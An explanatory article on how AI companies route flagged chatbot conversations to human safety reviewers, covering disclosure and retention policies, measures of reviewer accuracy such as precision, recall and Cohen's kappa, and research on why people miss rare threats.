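# Human review of flagged AI conversations: accuracy, capacity, insider risk and harm to reviewers

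## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini, automatically check users' conversations for signs that someone is breaking the rules or may hurt somebody. These checks flag conversations or accounts that may need attention, and users can also raise a flag by reporting what they have seen. Some of the flagged material goes to the human review layer, the people who read it and decide whether to act. This work is called safety review. Reviewers may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to more senior or specialised staff (an escalation). In rare cases the company then reports the user to the police on its own initiative (a referral).

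Software can scan every message, which no staff could do, but the wording of a message often leaves its intent unclear. "I'm going to kill him" may be a plan, a line of dialogue, a bad joke or a complaint about a brother. OpenAI gives this as its reason for using reviewers in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which says automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A person can read the rest of the conversation and see, for example, that the user has been drafting a screenplay for a month. The post gives no figures on how much better people are at this than software.

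### The basic terms, with a worked example

Suppose a company checks 100,000 conversations and 20 of them contain a real threat. The base rate, or the share of all checked conversations that contain a real violation, is then 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Suppose also that the automated system flags 200 conversations and 16 of those contain a real threat. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are not unrealistic for rare dangers.

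| | Real threat | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200) | 16 | 184 (false positives) |
| Not flagged (99,800) | 4 (misses) | 99,796 |

A false positive is a harmless conversation that the system or a reviewer wrongly treats as dangerous or rule-breaking. A miss is a dangerous or rule-breaking conversation that passes as harmless. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, here 16 out of 200, or 8%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%.

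The 8% precision in this example means that a flagged conversation is 400 times as likely to contain a threat as one picked at random. Precision is low mostly because so few conversations contain threats. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, because a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.98% of the conversations but would miss every threat.

If reviewers read all 200 flagged conversations, uphold 14 of the 16 real threats and wrongly uphold 6 of the harmless ones, precision rises from 8% to 70%. Recall falls from 80% to 70% because they dismiss two real threats. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations cannot find the four threats that the system missed.

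OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, so slight differences in how the company measures them can significantly change the numbers it reports.

### From detection to appeal at OpenAI

OpenAI set out its process step by step on 28 April 2026, days after its chief executive apologised to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that had suffered a mass shooting. The steps are easier to follow with an invented user, who spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about guard shifts, bag searches and side exits at a local courthouse, and mentions once that it is all for a thriller.

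The first step is detection, for which OpenAI uses classifiers (models that score content for categories such as violence), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material). The company acknowledges that some risks show only in a pattern, over a long conversation or across several. A tool that scores each message separately might pass all of the courthouse questions, because any one of them could come from a nervous juror.

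Content can also reach a reviewer through reports from users and outside bodies. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, also describes human investigators who searched for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, without waiting for a flag. Such searches are one of the few ways to find what the classifiers miss.

Much of what the tools flag probably never reaches a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response to problematic content in ChatGPT is to warn the user or block the answer automatically. That April post also reads as though trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, says only that the company's team "may review flagged content", which is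 more believable for a service with more than 900 million users.

If the courthouse conversation reaches a reviewer, the reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. A month of chapter drafts would make real violence seem less likely, while a question about buying a rifle would make it seem more likely. The reviewer must decide whether the activity breaks OpenAI's policies, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and whether the case needs a closer look than this stage allows. Otherwise the reviewer can dismiss the case or "deprioritise" it. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though a deprioritised case may stay open lower in the queue.

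When OpenAI bans an account, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones. Milder measures include a warning or a limit on sharing.

OpenAI escalates what it calls a limited subset of cases, those with indicators of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the level of risk against structured criteria that the company's post does not include, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It says its criteria are flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. The company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline for comparison.

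In the last stage, the user can appeal. OpenAI stated in the 2024 report that a human agent reads appeals against account terminations, and its current policy is to reverse the measure if the appeal succeeds. Appeals are a useful check on false positives, since users like the thriller writer who loses an account have good reason to complain, but they don't catch wrong dismissals, because nobody appeals against those. The April post offers no appeal against a referral, even though a mistaken one could bring armed officers to someone's door.

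### Threats to others and self-harm

Human reading of flagged content at OpenAI goes back at least to 2024, but many users learned of it from a post of 26 August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*. The post was long and mostly about mental health, but in it OpenAI disclosed that it routed conversations of users who were planning to harm others to "specialized pipelines". A small team reviewed them there and could ban accounts. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

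The reaction was hostile. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected objections from lawyers, writers and academics, and asked how OpenAI would work out where a user was. She also raised swatting, in which someone makes threats while posing as another person, so that armed police raid the victim. Safety review is vulnerable to this because the reviewer sees text and account data, neither of which proves who was typing.

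OpenAI now treats the two kinds of danger more alike in human review, though not in referrals to police. It introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. If its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get an alert with only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. Adults can now name a Trusted Contact in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an automated system first detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them directly. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notification.

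People now also read some self-harm conversations, but the outcome is a message to a relative or friend, and the user gets a warning before it goes out. Neither of OpenAI's posts on threats to others describes such a warning, and a company would have an obvious reason not to warn someone who might be about to attack.

### Quality rating is a different job

People also read conversations that nobody has flagged. In quality rating, they read ordinary conversations to score and improve a model's answers, rather than to decide whether a user is dangerous. News reports about "humans reading your chats" are often about this work. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the model flatter users less. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook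 users sharing private information*, described contract workers who reviewed chats to improve Meta's AI.

A quality rater judges whether the model's answer was good and doesn't need to know who the user is. OpenAI's contractors, for example, do not see usernames. A safety reviewer assesses what the user may be about to do, and often needs the account's history to tell. A rater's mistake slightly worsens some training data, while a safety reviewer's mistake can cause someone to lose an account or leave a threat unaddressed.

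Google is unusually open about running both quality rating and safety review. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers, users who turn off a setting called Keep Activity stop reviewers from reading their future chats to improve Google's services, provided they send no feedback. Human review to "protect Google, our users, and the public" continues even when the setting is off.

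In practice, safety review and review for model improvement overlap. Google's raters also assess whether Gemini's answers were harmful, which is close to a safety question. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even when the user has opted out of training, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

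### What the companies disclose

AI companies publish their rules on human reading of conversations in very different kinds of document. Anthropic's are mainly in two help articles, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *Data retention practices for Covered Models* for organisations that use its most capable models. Microsoft's are in the technical documentation for Azure, its cloud service, where businesses build products on models from OpenAI and others. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok chatbot and now named SpaceXAI, answers "Do humans view my conversations?" in a consumer FAQ. Meta's statements are the most scattered. *Privacy Matters* (2023) mentions "automated technology and people" reviewing interactions with Meta's AI, and the company's notice for the Quest headset describes vetted and trained staff reviewing voice recordings to improve products.

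| Company | Who reads flagged content | How long the company keeps it | Contractors | Who can opt out of human safety review | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained personnel | Business (API) logs: up to 30 days by default, longer if needed to prevent harm | Not stated for safety review | Approved business customers, with exceptions | Escalation criteria, size of the team |
| Anthropic | "A small set of approved reviewers", in its terms for organisations | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 | Not stated | Eligible business customers | Who reads consumers' chats, threshold for acting |
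| Google (Gemini apps) | Human reviewers | Up to 3 years once reviewed | Yes | No opt-out through the consumer settings | How employees and contractors divide the work |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Authorised employees, after review by AI | No period in its data-privacy documentation | No, employees only | Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" | How large a sample it reviews |
| Meta | "People", alongside automated technology | Unclear | Yes for quality rating, unclear for safety review | Unclear | Who does safety review |
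| xAI | "A limited number" of authorised personnel | 30 days after deletion by the user, longer for safety, security or legal reasons | Not stated | None mentioned for consumers | How long the safety exception lasts |

Anthropic removes deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days, unless its automated systems have flagged them as violating its policy, in which case it keeps them for up to two years. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* sets the same limits for business customers. The wording does not require a person to confirm the flag. If Anthropic follows this wording in practice, the 184 harmless conversations in the worked example would stay on file along with the 16 real threats. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and reviewed chats for up to three years, but these rules leave unclear how long it keeps a temporary chat that a safety reviewer has opened.

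Meta's retention period is hard to establish because, according to ConductAtlas, its privacy policy gives none for data from interactions with its AI. After xAI's coding tool had uploaded far more of users' data than its task required, chief executive Elon Musk promised in July 2026 that everything uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Taken literally, that would include conversations held back for safety, but an August 2026 copy of xAI's privacy policy at ConductAtlas still had the exception for data kept for legal, compliance or safety purposes.

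Opting out of human review is largely limited to business customers. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it stores nothing from that customer for human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or face limits on the service. The customer is the business that builds the product, so the people who use that product cannot opt out themselves.

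Businesses connect to OpenAI's models through its API, and approved customers can have their content left out of the monitoring logs. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. Under a newer arrangement, OpenAI's staff can't read a customer's content even after a flag, unless the customer shares it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert, investigates it, and can share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

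Anthropic has moved the same way, under pressure. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, saying that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the company softened the rule in September after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers, many of whom found retention difficult. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic now offers eligible customers an exemption until a new system is ready that will let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Those customers will also decide who reviews flagged activity (Willing, 2026).

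For these customers, people still review flagged conversations, but they are the customer's own employees. This protects trade secrets and patient records. It also means that the reviewers may be colleagues of the person who caused the flag, and that the AI company no longer sees false positives or wrong dismissals. Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen enterprise credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

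Outsiders have mostly had to reconstruct the rest from individual cases. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. According to press accounts of the arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human review team read them because of their severity, and the company told the police. The sheriff said the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. The sequence matches OpenAI's, but it became public through a police document. Brinsa could find no published account of who at Anthropic decides, how fast, or against what threshold. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that Stanford researchers who examined AI developers' privacy policies also complained of a general lack of transparency.

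### What decides which conversations people read

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone at the company has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. In the worked example, the system flagged 200 conversations and caught 16 of the 20 threats. If the company lowers the threshold so that the system flags 1,000 conversations and catches 19 threats, recall rises from 80% to 95%, but precision falls from 8% to 1.9%. Staff then have to read 800 more conversations to find three more threats. The company has to judge whether that is worthwhile, given how much harm a missed threat could do, how many staff it has, and how much it objects to strangers reading another 797 harmless conversations.

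In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier had scored its severity too low, and that it was tuning the thresholds. That was about blocking ChatGPT's answers, but flagging a conversation for review works by the same mechanism. Better models can ease the trade-off between missing harmful content and flagging harmless content, though a company still has to pick a threshold for live traffic. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a moderation model that scored 42% better on an internal test measuring precision and recall across all possible thresholds.

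Microsoft uses a second threshold to decide which AI reviews also need a human reviewer. When a customer's use of Azure looks suspicious, AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and the answers to them. If the automated review does not reach the required level of confidence, people confirm or correct the result, according to Microsoft's documentation on abuse monitoring. This greatly reduces the amount people have to read, but it also makes them less likely to see a mistake the model made with high confidence than one it made with low confidence.

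Some categories of content always go to a human reviewer, the clearest example being child sexual abuse material. When OpenAI's classifiers flag an image or video as suspect on its consumer services, the company temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI retains flagged images for manual review even when it has agreed to store nothing from a customer.

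Account bans come close to being such a category. OpenAI wrote in the 2024 report that the individual violations that may lead to a ban typically result from manual review, which suggests that a person usually judges each one. But an automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and may close the account after repeated misuse.

None of this shows a company what it has missed. To count misses, somebody has to read conversations that the system did not flag, ideally a random sample, and this is very inefficient when threats are rare. In the worked example, there are 4 threats among 99,800 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 4% chance of finding even one. If the reviewer finds none, the standard 95% confidence bound still allows for threats in up to 0.3% of unflagged conversations, or about 300 threats. With 16 caught, recall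 could then be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%. A more efficient design samples heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, but it will do little to find users whose coded language scored near zero.

The companies disclose little about whether their reviewers also read a sample of unflagged conversations. OpenAI wrote in the 2024 report that human raters periodically check its classifiers' outputs, but didn't specify whether they see unflagged conversations. Under one of its newer business arrangements, OpenAI may retain a sample of requests along with flagged content, but the review is automated. Microsoft's reviewers may open a customer's data only after the system has flagged it or when it forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. This is good for privacy, but it prevents the abuse reviewers from reading a random sample of unflagged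 traffic.

Quality raters read ordinary conversations in bulk, so they will sometimes find a threat that the classifiers missed. A company could use these findings to roughly estimate how many threats its classifiers miss. But Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, so a contractor who found a threat would not know which user wrote it.

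## Measuring how accurate the reviewers are

In the worked example, reviewers read 200 flagged conversations, upheld 14 of the 16 real threats and wrongly upheld 6 harmless cases. A real company would see only 20 upheld cases and 180 dismissals, and would not know which were mistakes. It has to test its reviewers to estimate how often they are wrong. AI companies publish almost nothing about such tests, so most of the evidence comes from social media moderation, medical screening and airport security.

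Reviewers could uphold about the right number of cases and still decide many of them wrongly, so checking the total is not enough. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. The model had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets, but it had also wrongly labelled 23.9% of the harmless ones, so the two errors cancelled out.

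### Cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure missed threats is to slip conversations the company already knows to be threatening or harmless into the reviewers' normal queue. The manager can then count how many of the known threats the reviewers upheld.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a hospital's breast-screening service by adding 100 mammograms to their normal workload over nine months. Half showed cancer, and all had invented names and matching records. No radiologist reported recognising one as a test. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, they missed only 12%. A manager who tests reviewers in a separate exam, where they know that many of the cases are real threats, will therefore probably underestimate how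 many threats they miss in their normal work.

Airports in many countries continually test their baggage screeners. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

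Fake conversations are harder to make than fake X-ray images. Safety reviewers look at a user's behaviour over time, so an invented threat needs an invented account history, and the company must make sure that a reviewer who confirms the threat doesn't trigger a real call to the police. Reviewers may also learn to recognise threats written by their colleagues. Old cases with the names changed are more realistic, but using them shows a real user's private conversation to more people. Either way, the company measures performance only on the kinds of threat it thought to include.

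The queue also needs harmless test cases, or a reviewer who upholds every flag will get a perfect score. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of ordinary people sorting emails, found that they kept 26% of phishing emails and binned 22% of genuine ones. People who were better at spotting phishing tended to be worse at recognising genuine mail (a correlation of -0.29), so part of their apparent skill came from being more suspicious of all email.

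Small samples also make accuracy hard to measure. The radiologists missed 15 of 50 cancers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44% for their true miss rate. Each radiologist saw about eight test cases on average, far too few to tell careful radiologists from careless ones. A company could measure a whole team this way within months, but would need much longer to judge individuals.

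The answer key can be wrong too. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) compared crowdworkers' labels with an expert's and found 11 cases in which most crowdworkers were right and the expert was wrong, mostly because the expert had overlooked a single word such as "we". If several good reviewers fail the same test case, someone should recheck the case before retraining the reviewers.

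### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

A company can also give the same cases to two reviewers, who don't see each other's decisions, and measure how often they agree. This measure, called inter-rater agreement, needs no answer key and can be used on real conversations.

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 cases. Each marks 50 as threats, and 30 of these are the same cases.

| | Reviewer B: threat | Reviewer B: harmless |
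|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: threat | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewer A: harmless | 20 | 930 |

The two reviewers agree on 960 of 1,000 cases, a raw agreement of 96%. But two people who each marked 5% of cases as threats at random would still agree on about 90.5% of them. They would both choose "threat" in 0.25% of cases (5% × 5%) and "harmless" in 90.25% (95% × 95%).

Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

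kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are arbitrary.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the category is, and neither kappa nor raw agreement is much use alone. If the two reviewers had each marked half of the cases as threats, the same 96% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that annotators labelling tweets agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam, but kappa averaged only about 0.25 across languages because scams were rare.

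For safety review, it helps to look only at the cases that at least one reviewer marked as threats. In the example there were 70 of these, and the reviewers disagreed about 40. For those 40 users, a ban or a call to the police might have depended on which reviewer opened the case. If one reviewer marked a case as a threat, there was a 60% chance that the other did too.

High agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two reviewers with the same training can have a high kappa and still miss the same coded phrase every time. *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* distinguishes agreement from accuracy in judgments of strangers, where people tend to agree about who seems threatening.

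### Expert re-review, and what counts as right

The last of the usual checks is to have an expert judge a random sample of finished cases again. Social media platforms typically measure quality this way, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta. The experts usually check a sample of the platform's enforcement decisions, so the result measures precision. In the worked example, experts who reread only the 20 upheld cases could find the 6 harmless ones but not the 2 threats that reviewers had dismissed.

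Experts have to sample dismissed cases to find wrong dismissals, and most dismissals are correct. If an expert rereads 50 of the 180 dismissed cases, there is about a 52% chance that the sample contains neither of the two mistakes. It is more efficient to oversample dismissals that had high automated scores or on which two earlier reviewers disagreed, and to correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall error rate. The expert should not see the original decision, because it could easily sway a close call.

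Agarwal and colleagues point out that the people who audit moderation usually have the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they measure. If the rulebook is wrong, consistently wrong decisions can score well in the audit. Reversals on appeal are a partial check, although appeals staff work from the same policy.

A reviewer's decision can also be "right" in two senses. It can apply the company's policy correctly, which an expert can often judge, or it can be right about whether the user would have hurt someone, which is much harder to know. If the company reports a man to the police and nothing happens, the police may have prevented an attack, or he may never have intended one. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a correct decision as one that matches the platform's fixed policy, given the same evidence. This makes accuracy measurable, but a company could score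 99% this way with a policy that is bad at finding dangerous people.

When a user whose conversation reviewers dismissed later attacks someone, hindsight distorts the judgement in the other direction. In mammography, according to Evans and colleagues, estimates of the share of cancers that radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the person rereading the old image knows that the patient was later found to have cancer. A company investigating a dismissal after an attack could mix the transcript with similar ones from users who attacked no one, and ask experts who don't know the outcomes to judge them all.

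### How often people agree in practice

Few figures on agreement between paid moderators are public, and the nearest evidence comes from research annotators and volunteers. In the hate speech study, annotators sorting tweets into three classes reached a kappa of 0.50. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had Arabic-speaking annotators judge posts that Facebook had removed. Kappa was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion of whether a post should be removed. Written rules seem to increase agreement, but the annotators still disagreed a lot even though they shared a language.

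*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreement during real moderation, using five years of logs from 24 communities on Reddit, where volunteers do most of the moderating. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions. Bots took part in nearly half of these disputes. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because the logs show a disagreement only when two moderators act on the same post. But the sample consists mainly of political and controversial communities, which probably argue more than most.

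When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the second moderator had been in the role 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but they counted the final action as the right answer, so their data cannot show whether the longer-serving moderators were more accurate or just decided last.

Clinical training doesn't remove disagreement. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had rated more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI described as "fair" reliability. OpenAI gave no kappa, but this agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if about half of the answers were undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were. The figure is only a rough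 guide to agreement in safety review, because the clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies rather than how dangerous the user was, and OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations.

Agreement can be much better among professionals who assess violence risk with a structured checklist. In Duits and Kempes (2023), *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, trained researchers applied such a checklist to Dutch people convicted of terrorism offences. Reliability was generally good to excellent, both between assessors (30 cases) and when an assessor repeated an assessment (33 cases), but six indicators had low reliability. *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* reports that 33 physicians and psychologists and 106 other staff who assessed written case descriptions agreed very well on whether the overall risk was low, moderate or high, but poorly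 on several individual items.

The Dutch assessors got these results under much better conditions than safety reviewers usually have. They worked from extensive court files about people whose identity and crimes were already known, while a safety reviewer may have a few pages of chat from someone who could be lying, joking or 13 years old. Still, a checklist costs little, and the results are a reason to measure agreement on each question as well as on the final decision. If reviewers agree that a case is high risk but not on whether the user has a weapon, the company may want to rewrite the weapon question.

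### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 using a simulated baggage screening task. Participants could look for as long as they liked, but the share of targets they missed was four times as high when only 1% of the images contained one as when half did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), got nearly the same result when participants searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food.

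The mammogram study suggests that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, and it can be stronger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Study | What people looked for | How common it was | Share missed |
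|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | Targets in artificial baggage | 50% / 10% / 1% | 7% / 16% / 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff | Tools among other objects | 50% / 10% / 2% | 10% / 19% / 31% |
| Evans and colleagues | Cancers in mammograms | 50% / about 1% | 12% / 30% |
| Association for Psychological Science | Illegal items in a game | Over 1% / under 0.15% | 8% / 73% |

The best summary of the research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separately measured how well people could distinguish targets from other things (sensitivity) and how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target (the criterion). When targets became rare, sensitivity did not change reliably, but people became much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals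 showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals are less likely to publish weak results.

People also seem to stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, and their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds wandered. Caution alone doesn't easily explain this, and the causes may differ between tasks.

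For a company, the relevant prevalence is the share of threats in the reviewers' queue, not among all conversations. In the worked example this was 8%, which is far from the hardest conditions in these experiments. But with the lower flagging threshold considered earlier, it was only 1.9%, or 19 threats in 1,000 flags. If reviewers missed threats at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found for targets at 10% and 1% prevalence, they would catch about 13 of the 16 threats in the shorter queue and about 13 of the 19 in the longer one. They would read five times as many flags to catch about the same number of threats. Particular kinds of threat, such as a plan to poison a relative, will also be much rarer in the queue than threats in general.

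### Whether this applies to reading conversations

Nearly all of this research is about images, and the evidence on text is mixed. In one simulated email job, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. But Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate such findings with real emails and found no significant difference in how much participants missed when phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of messages. Wei's work is a master's thesis, and the null result at 1% is weak evidence because each participant saw very few phishing emails at that rate.

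The image results may also not carry over in full because safety reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people this feedback after every trial. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen the category as examples become rarer. A reviewer who goes a week without seeing a real threat might then start to uphold flags on crude but harmless anger.

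People who know that targets are rare can become too cautious about reporting them, even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The experimenters told the students how common these cells would be but gave no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. Safety reviewers also know from experience that most flags are false.

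Reviewers of conversations probably miss more threats when threats are rarer, but data on guns in suitcases can't establish how large the effect is for them. A company could measure it directly by adding more known threats to one team's queue than to another's and comparing how often the two teams catch the same test cases.

### What reduces misses

Adding positive test cases can itself improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Students found more real targets when the experiment included 50 extra displays with feedback, either spread through the task or in one block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The extra targets seem to have worked by making students expect targets more often.

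The benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the test cases. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. If a company's only test cases are school-shooting plots, its reviewers might get better at noticing those plots but not at noticing a stalker.

Extra test cases can also increase false positives. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw were test cases, which had known answers and came with feedback. When half of the test cases showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but gave more false positives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each mammogram,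 so test cases may not be worth the effort if the company already uses two reviewers.

How the company combines reviewers' opinions greatly affects how many threats it catches. If each reviewer independently catches a certain kind of threat 40% of the time, a majority vote of three will catch it only 35% of the time. Among the students who missed 51.1% of cancerous cells, majority votes did slightly worse than individuals. Escalating the case if any of the three reviewers sees a threat would catch 78%, but it would also produce many more false positives. In practice it would catch somewhat less, because reviewers tend to miss the same cases.

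Reviewers could give a probability instead of a yes or no. On the labelling app, yes-or-no votes from nine people missed about 28% of the cancerous cells when 20% of the test images were cancerous. Epping and colleagues asked other participants how likely each cell was to be cancerous and used the known answers to correct for systematic underestimates. The correction turns a stated probability *p* into a new one, *f*:

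ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

If people consistently guess too low, β is positive. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.5, a stated 30% becomes 66%. Correcting each person's answers, averaging the answers of nine people and then correcting the average gave a miss rate of only about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting only the individual answers increased misses, so a company should test the whole procedure before relying on it.

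Some remedies are easier to adopt. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their participants a key for reversing their last answer, and this group missed 10% of the rarest targets, compared with 31% for the others. Many people had noticed the target just after pressing the wrong button. That is probably more common in a three-second task than in a ten-minute one, but an undo button is easy to add. A second look may also help. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier work in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it the next time. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets.

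Becker and colleagues list several other plausible ideas that have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

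### Other sources of error

The machine's label can influence the reviewer. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions, and their judgements became very similar to the software's. In safety review, a machine has already flagged every case in the queue, so this influence would counteract the effect of rarity and lead to more false positives, particularly among cases with high scores. It would also raise kappa, because both reviewers have seen the same label.

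People differ in how much an AI's label influences them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had made for tables of emissions data. Those with favourable views of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with negative views were more accurate overall, although they sometimes changed correct labels. Accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, when the task required people to supply corrections. A company could measure the label's influence by giving different reviewers the same test cases with a high score, a low score or no score. If decisions vary with the score, the company could hide it until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, although reviewers would still know that something had triggered the flag.

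Fatigue is easier to track, because a company already records when reviewers make each decision and how long they take. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded about a quarter of a second faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a success. A manager could plot misses on test cases against time into the shift. Becker and colleagues suggest using test cases to decide when someone needs a break, but they did not test whether the breaks would help.

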